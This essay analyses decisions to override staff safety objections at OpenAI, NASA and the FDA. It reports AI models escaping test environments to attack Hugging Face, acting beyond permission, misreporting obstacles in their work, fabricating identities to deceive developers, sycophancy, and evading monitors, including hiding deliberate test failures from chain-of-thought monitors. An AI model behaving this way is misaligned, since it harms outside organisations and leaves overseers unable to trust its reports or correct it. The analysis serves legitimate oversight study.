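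This is the closest to a full confession in any of the six cases, but it deserves some suspicion because it came after a bad result. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, the testers' comments were "hinting at something important", but hints are easier to recognize once the outcome is known. To judge how much weight the comments deserved, we would need to know how often testers feel that something is slightly off about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and it didn't report what the testers had felt about the others.

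Suppose one update in ten has a flaw like this one. The testers' unease then means a 47% chance of a flaw if they are as reliable as the careful reviewer described earlier, but only 15% if they are as jumpy as the other reviewer. Executives who had often heard the same mild complaint could reasonably have given it little weight.

The executives had less excuse for giving the A/B test so much weight. People tend to like a sycophantic model, so the trial users would have liked a flawed update about as much as a sound one, or more. Passing the test was therefore no evidence that the update was free of this flaw. The flaw itself probably came partly from relying on user approval, as the test did. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

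Anyone could have made that argument before the launch. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on related problems, but its launch process didn't test for sycophancy. Waiting would have done little harm, since the company thought the update too subtle to announce. So "the wrong call" seems a fair verdict on the reasoning, though for a narrower reason than most people gave. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human testers. Test results should often overrule a vague feeling, but these shouldn't have, because they didn't measure what the testers were uneasy about.

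OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. That policy would have stopped this update. But nobody has published how often such evidence raises false alarms, and a company that follows the promise to the letter may hold back sound updates because a tester disliked the tone. OpenAI's plan to add a sycophancy test looks like the better fix, because that test can clear an update as well as block one.

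### Emails about how the tests were run

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols. Months later, the models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. This account comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation whose reporters had seen the messages.

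The employees objected to how the company was testing, not to a launch, so by the definitions used so far this isn't an override of a launch objection. It belongs here because executives set the warning aside for the sake of a launch date, and because it shows a gap in reviews of launch decisions. Reviewers assume that the danger starts at release, but in this case the harm happened before there was a release to review.

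The executives' reply, as reported, would be a bad reason regardless of what happened next. It addresses the downside of delay but not the probability or size of the harm. An executive can't tell whether 3% is below the threshold without having a number in mind, and the goal of being "on time" doesn't provide one. A better reply might have been that the test environments were isolated from the internet and that somebody had checked this. The employees could have disputed that, because it is a claim about the risk.

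The public evidence is still thin. Newspapers quote the parts of an email that make the story, and the full exchange might include a substantive reply to the employees' concerns. It is also unclear whether the monitoring they wanted would have caught the breakout in time. If it would only have recorded the attack in more detail, then ignoring the emails was careless but didn't cause the harm. After the breakout, any earlier email about security seems prescient, but there may have been others about risks that came to nothing, which reporters had no reason to ask for.

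### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal exclusive *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

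Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, so the new model had regressed in an area where the company had just claimed progress.

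The decision had commercial drawbacks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that OpenAI had lost a new model the day before its annual developer conference. OpenAI has published no estimate of the lost revenue. The delay was fairly short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the Astra model that it released instead, is dated 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch would have been.

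Because the company bore much of that cost itself, the decision is decent evidence that it took the objection seriously. Some people suspected a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2. Jackson thought this unlikely, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

OpenAI had said it would build on the same base model while working on 6.1's faults. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra then did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure how closely a model's behavior matches what people want. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had withheld 6.1. So the delay probably removed some of the risk but left a good deal of it, though only a direct comparison of 6.1 with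 6.2 would show how much it removed.

Withholding 6.1 also left people using GPT-6 Astra, which had problems of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute reported the same day that in simulations GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, and had made up identities to deceive software developers. An executive should therefore have compared 6.1, which behaved worse, with a badly behaved model that was already on sale. The case for withholding 6.1 is weaker than if the alternative carried no risk, but two regressions in honesty and obedience still look like ample reason to wait a few weeks.

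Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI was right to withhold 6.1, and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said that the public information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted a way to find out how companies make such decisions. It isn't public whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on 6.1, or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for launching it. If anyone did, they were overruled, and nobody can now learn whether they were right, because the model wasn't released.

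### Iterative deployment and David Robinson's criticism

OpenAI generally defends releasing models under uncertainty as *iterative deployment*, in which a company releases a system, watches how people use it, and improves the safeguards with what it learns. This assumes that AI progresses in steps small enough for lessons from one model to apply to the next. Iterative deployment also addresses a weakness of testing, since testers can't imagine everything the public will do. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. The episode fits the theory well, because the company found the fault in two days and undid the release in about one more.

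David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and criticized the company's approach in an essay for The Atlantic. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He argued that failures are inevitable under that method and that their stakes grow as the technology becomes more capable (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, so that one person's mistake can't become a disaster.

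The arithmetic supports him up to a point. If each launch has an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 33% over 20 launches and 64% over 50. A company that learns from its failures can lower the 2%. But if the possible loss grows tenfold from one generation of models to the next, the chance of failure has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected loss the same, and trial and error lowers that chance mainly through learning from failures.

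OpenAI can reply that every method has failures and that small, early ones do the least harm to learn from. Nuclear engineers learned a lot from accidents too. They also understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how AI agents will fail, so slow planning by AI companies might guard carefully against the wrong accident. I think this is the best argument against copying the nuclear industry wholesale.

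This argument is weaker against layers of backup, such as the monitoring that the two employees asked for, because such layers help even when nobody has foreseen the particular failure. The Hugging Face attack also weakens the case for learning from deployment, because the models got out while OpenAI was still testing them, and another company was harmed.

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, but doubted that OpenAI's models would always change so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that gradual release can expose the public to harmful abilities before the company has dealt with them. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of OpenAI, called its post an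 excuse to "dump stuff in the real world".

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. In saying so, OpenAI concedes a good part of Robinson's case about the most capable models. Iterative deployment is still defensible for ordinary faults, where it has a decent record. An executive who overrules an objection by saying "we'll learn from deployment" should be able to say how quickly the company would notice the harm and whether it could undo it. OpenAI had good answers to both questions for the April 2025 update. For a model that can break into other companies' computers, a company needs good answers before the test starts.

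### The overrides that nobody investigates

Each of these six cases is known because something drew attention to it. The sycophantic update annoyed enough people that OpenAI had to explain itself. Reporters went looking for warnings about monitoring after the models had attacked Hugging Face. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because a newspaper found out about a cancelled launch. If an executive had overruled a tester in 2024 and nothing had gone wrong, there would have been no post-mortem, and the tester would have had little reason to call a journalist.

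This can badly distort how risky overrides appear. The careful reviewer from earlier raises 114 objections in 1,000 launches, and 16 of them are correct. Suppose executives overrule all 114 and one flawed launch in three causes harm. About five of the overrides, or 4.7%, would end in harm. Now suppose the press uncovers 80% of those overrides and 5% of the others. The public would hear of about ten overrides, 44% of which ended in harm. A reader who took the news coverage as a fair sample would think overruling this reviewer about nine times as dangerous as it is.

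Not all of the distortion favours objectors. Careless overrides that ended well by luck also stay hidden, and those are the ones a company most needs to hear about. When executives heed an objection and prevent a disaster, nobody writes about it because there is no visible event to report. Needless delays are just as hard to see, because users who went without the model don't know what they missed.

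The public evidence about these cases also depends on who is free to talk. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. Much of what is known comes from people who had left, or who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Staff who lost an argument and later decided that the executives had been right have no similar complaint to make public.

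All six cases come from OpenAI, which is therefore weak evidence that it overrules its staff more than other developers do. It may have more former employees who talk to reporters, or it may attract more reporters. The primary care study drew overrides at random from a software log, but AI developers publish no such log.

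## Two Space Shuttle launches and a drug approval, judged by their reasons

The reasoning behind a few overrides in other fields is documented. In 1986 and again in 2006, engineers advised against launching a Space Shuttle and their superiors launched anyway. In 2016, a senior official at the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved a drug that her reviewers wanted to reject. For each decision, we can find out what the objectors said, how good their evidence was, what reason the decision maker gave, what the fallback was if the objectors were right, and what would have changed the decision. None of this depends on how the decision turned out, so we discuss the results later.

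### Challenger and the cold O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the Shuttle's two booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA by teleconference not to launch with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. They feared that a cold, stiff ring would move into place too slowly when the rocket ignited. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

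Their evidence that night was thin. On the 53°F flight, hot gas had blown past the first ring and left jet-black soot between the first and second rings. But someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a 75°F flight, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he couldn't.

According to testimony before the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the advice but wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation.

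They gave two main reasons. In tests, rings had still sealed after technicians cut away 0.125 inches of rubber, more than twice the worst erosion found in this type of joint after a flight. They also said the second ring would seal if the first failed.

The engineers were worried about how fast a cold ring would move, and the first reason doesn't address that. Cutting rubber out of a ring shows how much damage it can survive. NASA did have some evidence about cold rings, which had sealed in two tests at 30°F, but those tests used a special device instead of a real joint.

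The second reason was that a second ring would act as a backup if the first failed. According to the Presidential Commission, however, NASA had officially decided in 1982 that this ring was not a dependable backup, because the joint bent open as pressure rose. Thiokol wrote in August 1985 that the second ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to do so between 170 and 330, and had only a slight chance after that. If the first ring sealed too slowly and failed, the second might therefore already be losing its ability to seal.

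Nobody seems to have asked what evidence would be enough to stop the launch. Lund testified that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, when they normally had to prove that it would. Miles Brundage feared the same burden of proof in OpenAI's account of GPT-2. The engineers could not have met that burden, since five of the joints held even on the morning of the accident.

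The managers also misjudged what they would lose by waiting. Early that evening Thiokol had suggested a delay until noon or the afternoon. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that the 53°F limit might stop NASA from launching until April. That would have been the effect of a permanent rule, but the managers were deciding about one launch. Waiting for a warmer day was a small loss compared with seven lives and a Shuttle, so even a very small chance of disaster was reason enough to delay.

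The engineers could have made a much better case from records that NASA and Thiokol already had. When the managers discussed temperature, they compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The commission added the undamaged flights.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights with ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
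| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.3%. The commission drew its line between cold and warm after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was, but it concluded that a careful analysis beforehand would have revealed the link between temperature and damage. The objectors were right, but they could have presented stronger evidence.

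Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. But all seven damaged flights returned safely, and the two organizations raised the amount of damage they would accept. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return becomes a reason to lower the standard for the next flight.

The objection that Thiokol's managers overruled also never reached the people with final authority. When a NASA manager asked at the end of the call whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. Hindsight may have made him more certain, but Hardy had said before the launch that he wouldn't go against the contractor.

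Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The decision to launch would have been just as bad if the joint had held, because the main reason for launching didn't address the objection and the fallback reason contradicted NASA's own paperwork. But the flight would then have been one more safe launch to cite the next time an engineer worried about the cold.

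### Discovery and two votes of "no-go"

In the Shuttle's next fatal accident, in 2003, Columbia disintegrated on its way home because foam insulation had broken off the fuel tank during launch. PBS (2006) reported that another piece came off when Discovery flew in 2005, but missed the orbiter. NASA removed the foam ramp it came from, but left dozens of smaller "ice/frost ramps", which covered brackets on the tank.

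Before Discovery's next flight, STS-121, NASA held a two-day review. Its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted "no-go" because they wanted the ramps redesigned first. They had serious evidence. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that engineers predicted four losses of ramp foam on this flight and that a NASA assessment rated the risk "probable/catastrophic". The engineers also warned that the next loss could be larger than any on earlier flights, because NASA had poorly controlled how the foam was made. Spaceflight Now reported that no Shuttle had flown before with a system formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

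Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch and publicly explained why the same day. SpaceRef's transcript, *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), records his reasons. He didn't accept the word "probable" because the Shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and had never been lost because of them. He argued that if foam did damage Discovery, the crew would still reach orbit. They could then try a repair, shelter on the International Space Station, and wait for a second Shuttle or a Russian Soyuz to fetch them. The Shuttle programme was also due to end in 2010 under the president's budget, so NASA had to accept some risk to the programme if it wanted to finish the station.

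Waiting would also have helped less than it seemed. NASA had briefly considered changing the ramps before this flight, but a large chunk of the redesigned ramp blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little, according to Spaceflight Now. In the expected-cost formula, *r*, the risk left after a delay, might have been as high as *p* if NASA had rushed the fix. O'Connor and Scolese could reply that they wanted a redesign that worked. Griffin wanted one too, but he preferred to fly a few missions while engineers worked on it without rushing.

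He also came close to stating what would have changed his mind. He said that without the station as a refuge and the means of rescue, he would have had to "think harder" about putting a crew on board.

The objectors agreed with Griffin about the crew. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said that they did not see the foam as a threat to the astronauts' safe return. *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts* reported that Scolese called the refuge plan vital to crew safety. Griffin overruled the two men only about the danger to the vehicle. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that O'Connor voted no-go partly to make sure that the decision reached Griffin. His vote therefore brought the objection to the top of NASA, which nobody managed to do for the objection of Thiokol's engineers.

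### Whether Griffin was right or lucky

Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later, but one safe flight is little evidence about the risk. To see why, we can work out what Griffin's 114 flights had already shown. NASA planned about 16 more, and he took "probable" to mean that a disaster should be expected over about that many flights. The table assumes that every flight carries the same risk.

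| Chance per flight that the ramps destroy a Shuttle | Chance of at least one such loss in 16 flights | Chance of 114 flights without one |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 2.6% | 34% | 5% |
| 1% | 15% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 89% |

Griffin was right about the label, because a clean record over 114 flights would be very unlikely if the ramps had an even chance of destroying a Shuttle within 16. But the same record is compatible with a risk of 2.6% per flight, or about one chance in three over the rest of the programme, which is far from safe. Discovery's safe return added almost no evidence, because it was about 96% likely even on the most pessimistic row.

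People who think Griffin was lucky can point out that his argument resembles the one about O-rings. Foam had come off the ramps on earlier flights, and the record of 114 flights counts only disasters as failures. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran NASA's space operations, admitted at the briefing that nobody could explain why larger pieces hadn't come off, given the cracks engineers had found underneath. Griffin called the mismatch between NASA's models and its flights a "red flag". He then proposed to fly partly to learn more, while NASA faced a 2010 deadline.

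His fallbacks also had a weakness that he didn't mention at that point in the briefing. The new ramps weren't ready, so a rescue Shuttle launched that summer would presumably have carried the old ones too, and might have been crippled in the same way as Discovery. The Soyuz option didn't have this problem, but each Soyuz carries only three people.

The case that Griffin reasoned well rests mostly on the crew's ability to shelter at the space station until rescue. Suppose the ramps had a 2.6% chance of crippling Discovery, the highest figure reasonably consistent with the flight record, and that shelter and rescue would fail one time in ten. The ramps would then have added 0.26% to the crew's risk of death. NASA had lost two Shuttles and their crews in 114 flights, or about 1.8%, so this would have raised the risk astronauts already faced by about a seventh. If rescue failed half the time,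 though, the added risk would be 1.3%, which is much harder to defend.

NASA had done some work to keep that failure rate down. Managers had reviewed the station's oxygen supply, and technicians were preparing the Shuttle Atlantis for a possible rescue. Nobody had ever carried out such a rescue, so the one-in-ten figure is a guess.

The danger to the vehicle is a closer call. Griffin said that he wouldn't want to continue the programme after another major accident, so he was risking the whole programme on each flight. Three flights at 2.6% would mean a 7.6% chance of losing it. But a long delay would have left part of the station unbuilt, because the 2010 deadline wouldn't move. An administrator could reasonably have decided either way. An error about the crew's safety would have been unforgivable, but there Griffin had a reason that met the objection and a fallback that the objectors accepted.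 I think the decision was sound, though it took a real gamble with the vehicle.

One safe launch can't prove that the shuttle was safe to fly, but Satellite Today's *Shuttle Discovery Launch Doesn’t Resolve All Problems* (2006) treated it as proof. It noted that engineers had found a fresh crack in the foam before launch, judged it safe to fly, and "were proved correct". Griffin didn't criticise O'Connor and Scolese when a reporter gave him an opening to do so.

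### Eteplirsen and the reviewers who said no

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that leaves boys with almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells. They lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. In 2016 no approved drug treated the underlying cause. Sarepta Therapeutics had developed eteplirsen for about 13% of patients, to make their muscle cells produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

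The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that patients do better. The company has to show an effect on a stand-in measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Here the measure was dystrophin in muscle. Everyone agreed that it was a suitable measure and that eteplirsen raised it, but they disagreed about whether the rise was large enough to predict a benefit.

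The best evidence came from 12 boys whose muscle the company sampled before treatment and after 48 weeks. Their dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how analysts treated readings too faint to measure. Only one boy gained more than 1%. Ellis Unger, who headed the responsible FDA office, thought a boy would need about 10% of the normal level to benefit, according to BioPharma Dive. The reviewers unanimously opposed approval. In a small earlier trial, the drug had also failed to improve how far boys could walk in six minutes.

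An outside committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the patient and consumer representatives, so the other members opposed it by 7 to 3.

Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen anyway. Her reasons, and the argument over them, are in the file on Unger's appeal, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, which begins with a memo by the FDA's acting chief scientist (Borio, 2016). Woodcock thought that earlier studies were too unreliable to fix a minimum useful level of dystrophin, and that any amount between undetectable and 10% was likely to matter. She had also told the committee that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but give little thought to rejecting one that works, a mistake that harms patients.

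That second argument is good, and it is the expected-cost comparison in different words. If a disease is fatal and has no other treatment, and the drug seems safe, approval should require less evidence than usual. But Woodcock also needed a reason to think that a rise of about 0.3% met that lower threshold, and 0.3% is at the very bottom of the range she considered important. Borio's memo calls Woodcock's rationale "very limited".

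The reviewers had a third option besides approving the drug or abandoning the boys. They wanted Sarepta to test at least 200 milligrams per kilogram a week, because much higher doses had a disproportionately larger effect in animals. The boys in the main study were getting 30. Unger worried that a dose too low to work would leave patients to deteriorate while they believed they were being treated. Borio added that some boys would need a permanent catheter for the weekly infusions.

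Woodcock also told the appeal board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without approval it wouldn't have the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. This was a real drawback of refusing approval, and a decision theorist would count it. But the legal test was only whether the evidence predicted a benefit to patients. An AI executive who tells a safety committee that the company needs the revenue is making much the same argument.

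Her fallback was the trial that Sarepta had to run after approval. "We eagerly await learning more" from it, she said, according to Fortune (2016). The trial could protect later patients from a useless drug, but it did much less for those who took the drug in the meantime. It might also be hard to run. Sarepta had already said that a placebo-controlled study was no longer feasible, because the company's early publicity had raised families' hopes so high.

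Woodcock set a test for approval in writing before she saw the results. On 3 June 2016 she wrote to Sarepta that she expected to approve the drug within four business days if new data showed "a meaningful increase in dystrophin". The results came in on 27 June and disappointed her, and the four days passed without an approval, but by 6 July she had told the reviewers that she would approve the drug anyway. Her letter had never said how large a "meaningful" increase was, so nobody could show that the drug had failed the test. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk has the same defect.

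Other parts of the file suggest that no result was likely to change the decision. Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. On 4 May 2016, before she had seen even drafts of the reviewers' final reviews, she told them that she had reached a different conclusion from theirs. Her final memo says that she had read Unger's, which he finished two days after hers. She explained that she already knew his views.

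An executive who announces a decision early may never hear the best version of the objection to it. One reviewer told the appeal board that he knew the research on dystrophin levels well and could have commented on Woodcock's use of it, but had kept quiet because she had already decided. Boisjoly had stopped arguing in 1986 for the same reason.

Unger's appeal exposed a gap in the FDA's procedure. The appeal board could examine only whether he had been heard and whether Woodcock had considered the evidence. It found both were true and recommended against sending the case back to her. But it noted that Unger had never received a formal review of his scientific argument, and that any informal review had come from Woodcock. It urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science or appoint a panel. Borio separately judged the data inadequate. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*,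 Califf deferred to Woodcock, writing that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. CQ Roll Call gives another reason, that he thought a political appointee shouldn't alter her decision.

Califf's restraint is easy to understand, since a commissioner who rewrites scientific decisions could do a lot of damage. An expert panel would have avoided that risk. Instead, the objection reached the commissioner without a formal review of whether it was correct.

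The FDA published the dissents along with the decision, so outsiders can judge it. The file closed in September 2016, before the confirmatory trial, so it contains no result that could bias the reader. It shows that Woodcock's decision was poorly reasoned, even though there may have been a defensible case for approval. She had good reasons to set a low standard, but she concluded that the drug met it without saying what it was.

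Suppose Woodcock put the chance that the approved dose helps at 60% and Unger put it at 5%. These figures are invented, but they fit the positions that the two took. If a reliable trial found a benefit, that would favour Woodcock's estimate by 12 to 1. If it found none, that would favour Unger's by only about 2.4 to 1, because even Woodcock expected the agency to be wrong sometimes. The bad result is usually the informative one for launches, but here it is the good result, because the objector was predicting failure as the normal outcome. A benefit that appeared only at a much higher dose would support the reviewers, who had asked for that test. Years of use without visible harm would be almost no evidence either way, since a safe drug that does nothing would look the same.

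## What AI developers write down when they accept a risk

The FDA published its reviewers' dissents alongside Woodcock's approval of eteplirsen, so anyone can compare the two sides' reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic also write down why they accept a risk, and they publish much of that reasoning. OpenAI mostly publishes its case for going ahead. Readers can test that case, but they seldom learn whether anyone inside the company argued against it.

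### What OpenAI has committed to record

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting staff reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the SAG's "decision and reasoning". If the chief executive, who has the final say, rejects the SAG's advice, the company should have the objection in writing. The commitment doesn't cover the chief executive's reply, so a later reviewer could find no record of why the company went ahead.

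OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for each major deployment, though it may summarise or redact that reasoning to protect safety or trade secrets. But an organisation can give reasons for launching without answering an objection, as the Challenger decision showed.

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did, rather than act on a guess about its plans, and judge that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce that it is lowering them and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

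OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 fills part of the gap. It commits the company to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. But the Safety Advisory Group's advice informs the justification only "as available and appropriate", and the writer doesn't have to state or answer objections.

OpenAI says in the same document that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. These are the *L* and *p* of the expected-cost comparison, so the company may already have the figures that a reviewer of an override would ask for first. But where practicable, it makes these estimates using tiers described in words, which can't be multiplied to calculate an expected cost.

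OpenAI records its risk assessments in a report on each model to comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which calls these transparency reports. For models under EU law, it will update the report if something, such as a serious incident, undermines the basis for accepting the risk. It will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. This is useful because it makes the company reconsider risks that haven't yet caused trouble. However, OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, and it releases models often enough that it could use this exception a lot.

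### Who writes the reports

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganized the staff who assess catastrophic risks from its models. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and handed subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for each subject report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks.

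TNW raised the concern that no single team now has a complete view. It also gave two reasons for the change: people may file warnings with a central team that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers know the systems better. The change can also make an override harder to judge later. If the assessor and the engineers settle a disagreement within their own team, it may never appear in a report to the SAG, and the SAG's records won't show that anyone objected.

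### The published case for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a weakness in monitoring that the company had admitted, which makes the release a good test of what the published reasoning reveals. OpenAI's monitoring systems look for misbehaviour in a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

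In its post of 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards, including chain-of-thought monitoring, were sufficient and that it wanted to be transparent about the remaining risks. The post did not mention the loss of monitorability. Readers learned of it two days later from the safety overview and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety document that came with the release. Anyone who relied on the earlier post would have thought chain-of-thought monitoring was a stronger safeguard than it was.

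The system card has the figures for both sides of the argument.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Drew a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
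| Controlled its own chain of thought when asked to | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Monitor of the chain of thought caught it failing a test on purpose, after testers told it to hide this | nearly 100% | under 11% |

OpenAI argues that a model's own good behaviour protects people more than monitoring does, and that Astra behaves better than Sol. It adds that its worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. It also saw no sign that the model could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Unlike Thiokol's main reason, this reasoning addresses the objection directly, because weaker monitoring matters less if the model behaves better.

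The halving of serious flags is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in that test by judging the chain of thought, which had become less revealing. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to catch only 37% of Astra's for the two models to be equally bad. Such a large drop seems unlikely when nobody has told the model to hide, because many of the flagged actions, such as deleting data, leave traces. The tests with barriers and decoys also depend more on what the model did than on what it wrote. Astra probably does behave better than Sol, but the margin is less certain than the flags suggest.

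The point about researchers telling Astra to evade is only partly right. In ordinary tests, without any such instruction, monitors that read only the chain of thought also did worse on Astra than on Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and left out what they needed. In another test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor reading its chain of thought caught every attack when nobody had mentioned the monitor to Astra, but well below 100% when researchers had, even though they didn't ask Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack, and the live system works that way. This supports the release, although monitors that could see actions also did worse on Astra than on Sol across most of the ordinary tests.

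Deliberate underperformance is the hardest problem for OpenAI's case. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect Astra covertly failing tests on purpose. Such failures can't have hidden much in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had already given Astra the top rating. But OpenAI also rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement and below Critical in biology, and a model that held back could produce either result. Nothing in the card suggests that Astra did this, but an objector could still fairly say that these two ratings rest on tests the model was able to fake.

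OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. This nearly meets the Frontier Governance Framework's call for a statement of conditions, but OpenAI didn't say where the limit is. If the next model is even harder to monitor, executives could release it and say it hasn't reached the limit.

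The governance framework also has a provisional scale for loss of control, whose middle tier includes the ability to reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring. In the card, OpenAI rates Astra only on the Preparedness Framework's three kinds of ability, which don't include loss of control, so readers can't find out where the company put the model on the provisional scale.

OpenAI revised the card on 9 September and logged the change. It added that a model that never misbehaves in a test may still misbehave elsewhere. The log is good practice because it separates what OpenAI published at launch from what it added later. The log can't show whether the executives had weighed that limitation on 3 September.

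### One sentence about the Safety Advisory Group

The card describes the SAG's part in the Astra decision in only one sentence, where OpenAI writes that an internal report on the safeguards informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient". Readers would naturally take this to mean that both found the safeguards sufficient, but the sentence would also be true if the SAG had recommended waiting and the leadership had disagreed.

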